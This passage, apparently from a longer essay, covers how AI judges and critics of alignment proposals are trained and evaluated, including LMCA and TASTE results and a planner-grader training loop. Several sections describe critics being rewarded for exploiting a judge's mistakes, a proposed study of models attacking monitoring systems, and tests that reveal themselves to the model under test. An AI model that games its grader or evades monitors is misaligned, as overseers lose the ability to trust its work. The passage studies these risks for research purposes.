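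A simple way to train the model would be to compare its average digit with the expert's rating. But a model that was torn between 0 and 4 would then get full marks for a critique that deserved 2. The researchers instead gave the model a target probability for every digit, in the shape of a bell curve centred on the expert's rating:

target(d) ∝ exp(−(d − r)² ÷ 2σ²)

loss = −Σ target(d) × log p(d)

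Here d is a digit, r is the expert's rating on the same scale, p(d) is the probability the model gives that digit, and σ sets the width of the curve. For example, if r is 2 and σ is 1, the target is about 40% for 2, 24% each for 1 and 3, and 5% each for 0 and 4. Training penalises the model only slightly for choosing a neighbouring digit, which makes sense because the expert could easily have chosen it too.

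The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and made three passes through each training set. In all five cases, the trained model ranked the test critiques better than the original did. On average, training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained models often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of reasoning in writing and having their ratings averaged over three attempts.

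Three passes were too few. On one of the splits, the researchers trained the model for twelve passes, using 262 critiques instead of 343 so they could hold some back for checking. The error on test critiques fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve. It kept falling even as the model came to reproduce its training ratings almost exactly, though such a close fit often makes a model worse on new examples. The result comes from a single split, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

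If each of those 262 critiques took an expert 5 to 15 minutes to rate, the ratings took about 22 to 66 hours in total. Training on 79,000 peer reviews didn't make OpenReviewer competitive at finding weaknesses. Predicting a rating is easier than writing a critique, but a trainer with a limited budget still has some reason to prefer a few hundred careful ratings to a large pile of text without labels.

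### Did the judge learn substance?

Much of the improvement came from the worst critiques. In one of the test sets, 100 critiques had an expert rating of 0.1 or less, and the original model liked many of them:

| Writer of the very weak critiques | Number | Original model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
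| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The fall in ranking error shows that the judge didn't just stop giving high ratings. That alone could produce the last column, but lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't change the order.

A more serious possibility, which Cooper and colleagues had warned about, is that the judge learned to recognise who wrote a critique. Models wrote so many of the weak critiques that a judge would put many pairs in the right order just by marking down anything that read like a model's work. That judge would still have overrated the weak critiques that people wrote, whereas the trained judge stopped doing so. But the numbers are small, since 10% of 42 is only about four critiques.

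The 29% may also reflect how the critiques were selected. Other judge models helped choose the model-written critiques, partly by rating them highly, so the weak ones in the dataset are more likely than usual to fool a judge. Qwen may have overrated them because they were fluent and confident, or because the team had selected critiques with mistakes that models tend to miss.

The researchers tested the judge on critiques reworded to make the same points. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model. If it had mainly memorised phrases that went with low ratings, the advantage should have shrunk. This is good evidence that it wasn't relying on the kind of shortcut BERT used when it chose warrants by looking for "not".

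The test is less informative about other shortcuts. Even before training, Qwen gave the rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals, so the rewriting doesn't seem to have removed whatever led it to overrate weak critiques. That could have been a misunderstanding of the arguments or a feature of the critiques' style.

Translating the critiques into Mandarin changes the wording completely. After three passes of training, the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five splits. The researchers suspected they had stopped training too early. On the split they trained for longer, the error on Mandarin critiques fell from 0.098 to 0.084 after three passes and 0.055 after twelve, almost as low as in English. This suggests that the extra training taught the model something that doesn't depend on English, at least on that split.

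Translation preserves the number and order of a critique's points, its length relative to other critiques, its confidence and its generality. A judge could use any of these features without following the argument, and the researchers acknowledge that superficial cues may survive paraphrasing. Some of the features are partly legitimate signs of quality. Very general critiques deserve low ratings under the rubric, so a judge that learned to mark them down would often be right, but it might also miss the occasional general point that defeats a text.

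Neither test shows whether the judge uses the text being critiqued. A tester could check by removing the text and asking the judge to rate the critique alone, as Niven and Kao did when they removed the claims and reasons. If the ranking error hardly rose, the judge would be relying on the critique's own features. A stricter test would keep the critique and change the text. In Alice's case, the objection about infinity should get a high rating if she says nothing about infinite cases and a low one if she excludes them. A judge that gave it the same rating both times would have missed that the objection's quality depends on what she wrote.

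Pairs like Critiques 1 and 3 would also help, since they share a style and a conclusion but only one gives the right reason. An expert could make more such pairs by changing the decisive step in a strong critique and leaving the rest alone. A judge that rated both versions highly would be making the same mistake as Claude Opus 4.

### How good current models are

Untrained models have also become better judges. Since August 2026, the team has published a Conceptual Reasoning Index, in which LMCA counts for 60% and two other tests count for 20% each. The first checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever rates two things together as more likely than one of them alone. The second has multiple-choice questions on decision theory, including cases where an agent faces a copy of itself or someone who can predict its behaviour.

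As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Human ratings contain some noise, so even ideal ratings wouldn't match them perfectly. From the agreement between experts, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85. Perfect scores on the other two tests would then give an index of 91:

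0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Developers have released newer models since then, and scores had been rising roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so the record is probably higher now. The index doesn't directly measure skill at judging critiques. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because with a lower score it couldn't have reached 73.6 even with perfect scores on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues write that the best LMCA scores were still well below the ceiling, and they loosely expect models to start reaching it around August 2027.

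At that point, LMCA scores would no longer distinguish a good judge from a better one. A model might even score above 85 by learning the main rater's quirks, without getting any better at recognising sound critiques.

Written reasoning may help models more than it used to. In the 2025 paper, it had mixed effects, lowering the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raising that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers had trained models to reason mainly about mathematics and code, and that this training didn't carry over to the task. The later results for Opus 4.8 look better, although its error without reasoning is only an estimate.

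Researchers can also use LMCA to check whether other training damages a model's judgement. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained two Gemma models to avoid large gambles and found no measurable change in how well they rated critiques. Training the models to adopt an unrelated persona made their ratings slightly worse, raising the larger model's average error from 0.318 to 0.347. Someone who fine-tuned a critic on human reviews could similarly check whether learning to sound like a reviewer had made it worse at rating critiques.

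### From a judge to a critic

A critic needs ratings for critiques that no expert has seen. A judge model can produce them from LMCA using Cooper and colleagues' method, which shows the judge the rubric and the rated critiques of the same text. If a text has three rated critiques, the judge decides where a fourth belongs among them, which is easier than rating it without examples.

The method works best when the existing critiques include both good and bad ones. In the 2025 version of LMCA, 163 of the 442 texts had only one rated critique, and many others had only bad ones. A newly posted alignment proposal would have no rated critiques, so an expert would have to rate a few before the judge could start. The judge may also be least reliable when a critique raises a new point. Suppose the rated critiques of the invented proposal are about the copied checker and the budget, and a new critique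 points out that the checker may list so many trivial problems that the raters stop reading. The rated critiques don't cover this point, so their ratings offer little guidance on how much it matters.

Training a critic against the judge makes the judge's mistakes more important, because the critic is rewarded for finding them. Suppose a critic can write only very weak critiques, and the judge wrongly gives 29% of them a rating of 0.9 or more, as Qwen did before training. If the critic writes ten drafts whose ratings are independent, the chance that at least one gets such a rating is:

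1 − 0.71¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The critic would nearly always have a weak draft with a high reward, and training would make drafts like it more common.

Fine-tuning makes the judge harder to fool, but not impossible. The trained judge gave none of the 58 weak model-written critiques a rating of 0.9 or more. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have a 56% chance of making no mistakes on a sample of that size. Across 500 drafts, it would almost certainly make at least one, and reinforcement learning can involve hundreds of thousands of drafts. The 58 critiques also came from models that nobody had trained to fool this judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training models against such judges as a natural next step and predicts that the models will find many ways to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

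The critic could learn to exploit a difficulty the experts had in rating critiques. When a critique is vague but points towards a good objection, a rater who already has that objection in mind may give credit for it. Cooper and colleagues noticed that models sometimes seem to make a correct point by accident and then show in the next few sentences that they haven't understood it. If the judge has learned the raters' leniency, a critic could get higher ratings by leaving those sentences out, without understanding any more than before.

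A trainer can look for such tricks by regularly asking experts to rate the critiques that the judge rates highest, without showing them the judge's ratings. If the two sets of ratings start to diverge, the trainer can stop training or add the new expert ratings to the judge's training data. LMCA did something similar by adding model-written critiques that its best judges had rated highly. Checking 200 critiques of short texts would take an expert 17 to 50 hours each time, and critiques of full alignment proposals would take longer.

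## Judging and criticising alignment proposals

Expert ratings are useful labels only if experts mostly agree, and alignment researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. The best measurements of this disagreement come from TASTE, the test in which models pick which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and worked out questions that could have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but new attacks still get through. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45.

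For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short proposals. Several rounds of filtering, mostly by models, reduced these to three, favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Opus 4.6 then polished those three. This produced 135 proposals in total, all for experimental research. One proposed testing whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully after seeing how the system behaves, including how long it takes to respond.

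Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), stated their confidence, and usually wrote comments. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

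Baig and colleagues used these scores to form pairs of proposals that the same researcher had judged. They kept a pair only if that researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final test has 92 pairs drawn from 50 of the proposals.

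The right answer for each pair is one researcher's preference. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, and four supplied none. To estimate how well people would do on the test, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had judged the same proposals but hadn't discussed them with the researcher who supplied the answer. Often none of them had scored both proposals, so the team took the two scores from different people. Leaving out ties, these scores matched the answers 77% of the time, though the figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if the limit on appearances had removed different pairs. On the 50 pairs where one of these researchers had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

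A model wrote all the proposals, so their faults may differ from those in human-written ones. When the team asked researchers to compare the two kinds, they preferred each about half the time. But the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result is mostly noise. In an informal trial in December 2025, the team entered two model-written proposals, chosen from 40, in a real selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

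### Models close to chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the right proposal in 60% of pairs, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest, 41%. Guessing would score 50% on average, but a guesser can get lucky on a test this short. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

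Here p is the expected score and n is the number of pairs. With p = 0.5 and n = 92, the margin is about 0.10, so a model guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the top of that range and every other model is inside it.

Even Fable 5's score is weak evidence of skill, because the team tested so many models. If 19 people guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one got 55 or more pairs right, which is roughly Fable 5's score. But Fable 5 was the only model that improved with longer reasoning in both versions of the test, which is some further evidence of skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in the harder version, where it scored one proposal at a time.

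Chance does not easily explain the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers' 77%. But the calculation treats the 92 pairs as independent, and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Removing those four leaves 52 pairs and widens the margin of error to about 14 points. On these pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, so the gap could be due to chance. Removing the four proposals also lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 56% to 40%, which shows how much a few proposals can affect a score.

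The test therefore can't rank the models or show whether the best one has any skill, but it does show that most of them predicted these researchers' preferences less accurately than other researchers did. Developers have released newer models since the paper came out in August 2026.

### What swayed the models

The order of the two proposals affected some models' answers. For the most sensitive model, swapping them changed the probability it gave to each proposal by an average of 25 percentage points. For Fable 5 the change was only four points, about the same as when it answered twice with the order unchanged. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

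Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Like the researchers, they had been told to judge each idea on its merits instead. But when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs with different questions but only 31% of the pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question improved five leading models' scores on the shared-question pairs by an average of 17 points. There are only 18 such pairs, so the 31% and the 17-point gain are rough. A critic with the same habit would often complain that a proposal strays from its question, which may be true but which these researchers wouldn't count as a substantive flaw.

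The models' answers to other questions also contained useful information that their choices didn't reflect. The team asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more novel and, separately, which was more important. Their answers about novelty correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But those answers had almost no connection with the models' own choices, which followed their answers about importance, and these correlated at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Identifying a feature of a proposal is evidently a different skill from judging how much that feature matters, and a critic needs both to find a central flaw.

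### Showing models past judgements

Another part of the study comes closer to training on records of critique. Baig and colleagues gave models the full proposals for 30 of the questions, with the researchers' scores and comments but without low-confidence judgements. They then tested the models on pairs from other questions. Some models also received the researchers' scoring rubric.

| Model | Neither | Rubric only | Examples only | Both |
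|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average | 47% | 55% | 51% | 55% |

The rubric raised the average score by about seven points. Adding the examples to the rubric raised the scores of Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered Opus 5's, and left the average unchanged. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, so the test can't show which models learn well from examples. It also provides no evidence that dozens of recorded judgements are more useful than a page of instructions.

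The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a given researcher favoured. One explanation based the predicted scores on the researcher giving mostly 3s, disliking projects that depended on synthetic data, and having marked down a similar proposal. It hardly addressed whether either experiment would work.

The task partly encourages this, because the models had to predict a particular researcher's judgement rather than give their own, so noticing that person's habits was a reasonable strategy. Fine-tuning a critic to imitate the same comments would create a similar incentive. The critic could lower its loss by learning that one researcher always objects to synthetic data, even where it would do no harm.

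### Why researchers disagree

The team measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. For proposals that answered the same question, the results depended on confidence:

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
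| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The initial 53% agreement is barely above chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion. For these preferences, requiring a two-point gap between the scores raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons.

The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points, and the rise from 59% could be chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement with others rose only from 59% to 62%. But averaging the partners' first scores without a discussion gave 57%, so the discussions may have done more than cancel out random differences.

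To find out why researchers disagreed, Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave | 23% |
| Different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty matter | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
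| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Discussion can clear up misreadings, gaps in knowledge and confusing text, which together account for about a third of the disagreements. It is less likely to resolve disagreements that come from the two most common causes. In one discussion about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), both researchers kept their first choice. One preferred a simple first test of whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces. The other thought this proposal added nothing to the question and cited research that made a different proposal look promising.

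These two causes would also divide people who rate critiques. Researchers with different expectations will disagree about whether a critic is right that a method won't work on new models. If the critic objects that an idea isn't new, they may agree but dispute whether that matters. A critique's label would then depend on which researcher happened to reply.

### What this means for raw comments

A typical comment on an alignment proposal resembles a judgement from before the discussion stage. One person reads the proposal, perhaps quickly, and replies without stating how confident they are or checking their interpretation with anyone. A simple model shows how unreliable such labels could be. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

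agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% implies that q is about 0.62, so 38% of the labels would be wrong. A majority vote of eleven such researchers would be right about 80% of the time. That would take a lot of researchers' time in such a small field, and it would work only if their mistakes were independent. If they disagree because they value different things, there may be no better proposal to identify.

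The calculation may be too pessimistic for critiques. Raters in TASTE gave an overall preference, whereas a good critique identifies a step that fails, and other people can check that step. Experts who rated conceptual arguments in Cooper and colleagues' study agreed fairly well, though judges in the AI-Plans contests sometimes gave the same critique very different marks.

A trainer using raw comments could therefore separate each objection from the commenter's overall opinion of the proposal, then ask other researchers whether the objection is correct and how much it matters. This filtering would leave fewer but more useful comments. The results from TASTE also support recording raters' confidence and letting them discuss disagreements before their ratings become labels. Baig and colleagues recommend asking people to judge proposals in their own narrow areas, because many disagreements came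 from different expectations about how techniques would perform.

### Training a planner with written feedback

Critiques can also train the model that produces the research. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to read an alignment proposal and plan the best first experiment for it. They had about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing, all from research fellowships. The training loop has five steps:

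1. Haiku 4.5 writes plans for the training proposals.
2. An expert writes a detailed review of each plan and scores it from 0 to 100, where 50 is the level of a median alignment researcher.
3. A second copy of Haiku 4.5, the grader, learns to reproduce the reviews and scores through supervised fine-tuning.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the planner to earn higher scores from the grader.
5. After 250 training steps, the expert reviews some of the planner's new plans, the grader trains on those reviews, and reinforcement learning resumes.

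The fifth step is meant to limit over-optimization. Fresh reviews can correct the grader's mistakes about the planner's newer plans before the planner learns to exploit those mistakes.

For comparison, the researchers first trained the planner directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 scored plans and raised the average score by 18 points. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method achieved:

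share of gain = (score after training − starting score) ÷ 18

An untrained grader achieved 39% of the gain, or about seven points, before over-optimization began. A grader with a rubric in its prompt achieved about 35% using about a thirtieth of the expert reviews. The fine-tuned graders achieved the full gain with about a tenth of the reviews.

However, the "expert" was a model, Claude Opus 4.5, standing in for a person. On TASTE, Opus 4.5 matched the researchers' preferences in 54% of pairs, which is close to guessing. It may be better at assessing detailed plans than at choosing between short proposals, but the 18-point gain shows only that Opus 4.5 preferred the new plans, and alignment researchers might not have agreed.

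Even the reduced workload would be heavy for a human expert. The lighter version of the method started with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 in each later round. If a researcher took half an hour to review a plan, the first 3,000 reviews would take 1,500 hours.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the written reviews were necessary, but only on a different task, training Qwen3-8B to write short stories. When the grader learned only to predict the expert's scores, over-optimization began within 200 steps in every round. Graders trained on the written feedback resisted over-optimization much better. With the same amount of data, graders trained on feedback alone did as well as those trained on both feedback and scores.

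The written feedback may have helped by explaining what was wrong with each story. But the other graders could also write out an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only grader had to give a number immediately, so the extra reasoning may account for some of the difference. The judge fine-tuned on expert ratings of critiques also gives a number without reasoning, so it might be similarly easy for a critic to exploit.

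The study measured the quality of plans rather than critiques. Its grader learned to write reviews of alignment plans from recorded reviews, but the researchers checked only how closely its scores tracked the expert's, so it is unknown whether the faults it named were real.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a critic on recorded human critiques of alignment proposals and tested it on new proposals. The nearest attempts put human judgements in a prompt, trained on model-written critiques, or taught a model to rate critiques rather than write them.

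The comments Baig and colleagues collected would allow a small version of this experiment. Four researchers judged each of the 135 proposals, producing up to 540 sets of comments, and the team shares the data with AI safety researchers on request. A trainer could use the comments on 30 of the questions and test the critic on proposals for the other 15. Nobody has rated the comments, so experts would first have to decide which ones identify real flaws. They would also have to rate the critic's objections, including any that none of the four researchers had made.

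The planned Alignment Journal could eventually provide longer and more careful critiques, though its editors expect few submissions at first. They expect to show each reviewer an AI-written report only after the reviewer has submitted a review, so that the report doesn't influence it. Reviewers will still be allowed to use AI tools, so the reviews won't be purely human.

### Can people tell good alignment research from bad?

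Better labels help only if people can judge the research. In 2022, OpenAI published a plan to train language models to do alignment research while people reviewed the results. Other models would help the reviewers by criticising the research or dividing hard questions into easier ones. The plan is attractive because reviewers only have to recognise a good idea, not come up with it. A capable model may also already have most of the ability it needs, so the reviewers' feedback would only have to bring it out.

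One objection is that the plan resembles teaching a model Go by asking people who don't know the rules to rate its moves. The model would learn which moves look clever to them. Important insights can also seem wrong at first because they contradict what people believe, and dividing a question into parts doesn't help if the parts rely on the same beliefs. Rewarding one insight may also just teach the model to repeat it. For example, a critic rewarded for the objection about the copied checker might raise it against every proposal with a checker and get no better at finding other flaws.

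Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that produces experimental results. People have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, where experiments test competing interpretations, and a lot of alignment research works the same way. Companies also have strong reasons to get better at evaluating AI-written science in general. An AI system that only matched the best human researchers would still be very useful, so people wouldn't need to evaluate work far beyond their own ability.

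Carlsmith is less confident about conceptual research, such as criticising an alignment method that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to find out which forms of AI assistance help people judge conceptual work. Carlsmith accepts that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so even the goal of matching the best experts leaves open who decides which experts are best.

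TASTE complicates the distinction between the two kinds of research. All its proposals were for experiments, yet researchers initially agreed on only 53% of their preferences. This is consistent with Carlsmith's view, because experiments help people judge research once there are results. But someone who criticises a proposal has to predict what the experiment will show and whether the answer will matter, which is largely conceptual work even when the research itself is not.

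A large trial of AI reviewers at a general AI conference found a similar limit. According to the Alignment Journal's editors, all 22,977 papers that went to full review at AAAI-26 received an AI-written review as well as human ones. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine aspects of quality, especially for finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance and tended to nitpick. Only 13.8% of the reviewers said that an AI review had changed their evaluation. The journal plans to use AI first to look for mistakes that an editor can easily check.

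Bowkis and colleagues doubt that even experimental alignment research is easy to evaluate. Someone who tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model does. An AI doing this research may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to check for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

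Using many AI critics may help less than it seems, because they can share blind spots. Suppose ten critics review a proposal and each has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that their shared training left them all unable to see the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues make the same argument about safety evidence, where ten studies that share a mistaken assumption may look like ten separate reasons to trust a model.

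In a reply to Carlsmith, one reader argued that this gives research on AI capabilities a lasting advantage. Revenue eventually shows whether a more capable system is useful, and developers can recover from a failed attempt. Alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong, and a bad enough mistake could be permanent. A commenter on *Automation collapse* wrote that nobody has yet developed a good argument that people can recognise when automated safety research is correct.

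Bowkis and colleagues agree with Carlsmith that the problem isn't hopeless and that human approval isn't enough. They differ mainly on how much of the important work experiments can check before a mistake becomes dangerous. If experiments can check most of it, a critic trained on imperfect human labels could be useful because later results would expose its errors. If they can't, the critic's mistakes could remain in the research that people rely on.

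Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to train models for tasks that people judge badly. One is to improve the judgements, for instance by dividing a task into parts or holding a debate. Some parts will still require difficult judgements, and a debater can hide an error in an argument too long to check. The other is to train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. Training a critic on peer reviews or forum debates and then using it on alignment proposals is an example of the second approach. But a tester can't measure how well the skill carries over without some way to tell whether the critic is right about alignment.

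Completed research offers a partial solution. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on projects whose results came out after the models' training data ends. A tester could give a model the original proposal and compare the model's objections with the problems the researchers later ran into. This would work best for flaws that a single experiment on current models can expose. If the model objected that a method would fail on much more capable systems, the project's results couldn't show whether the objection was right.
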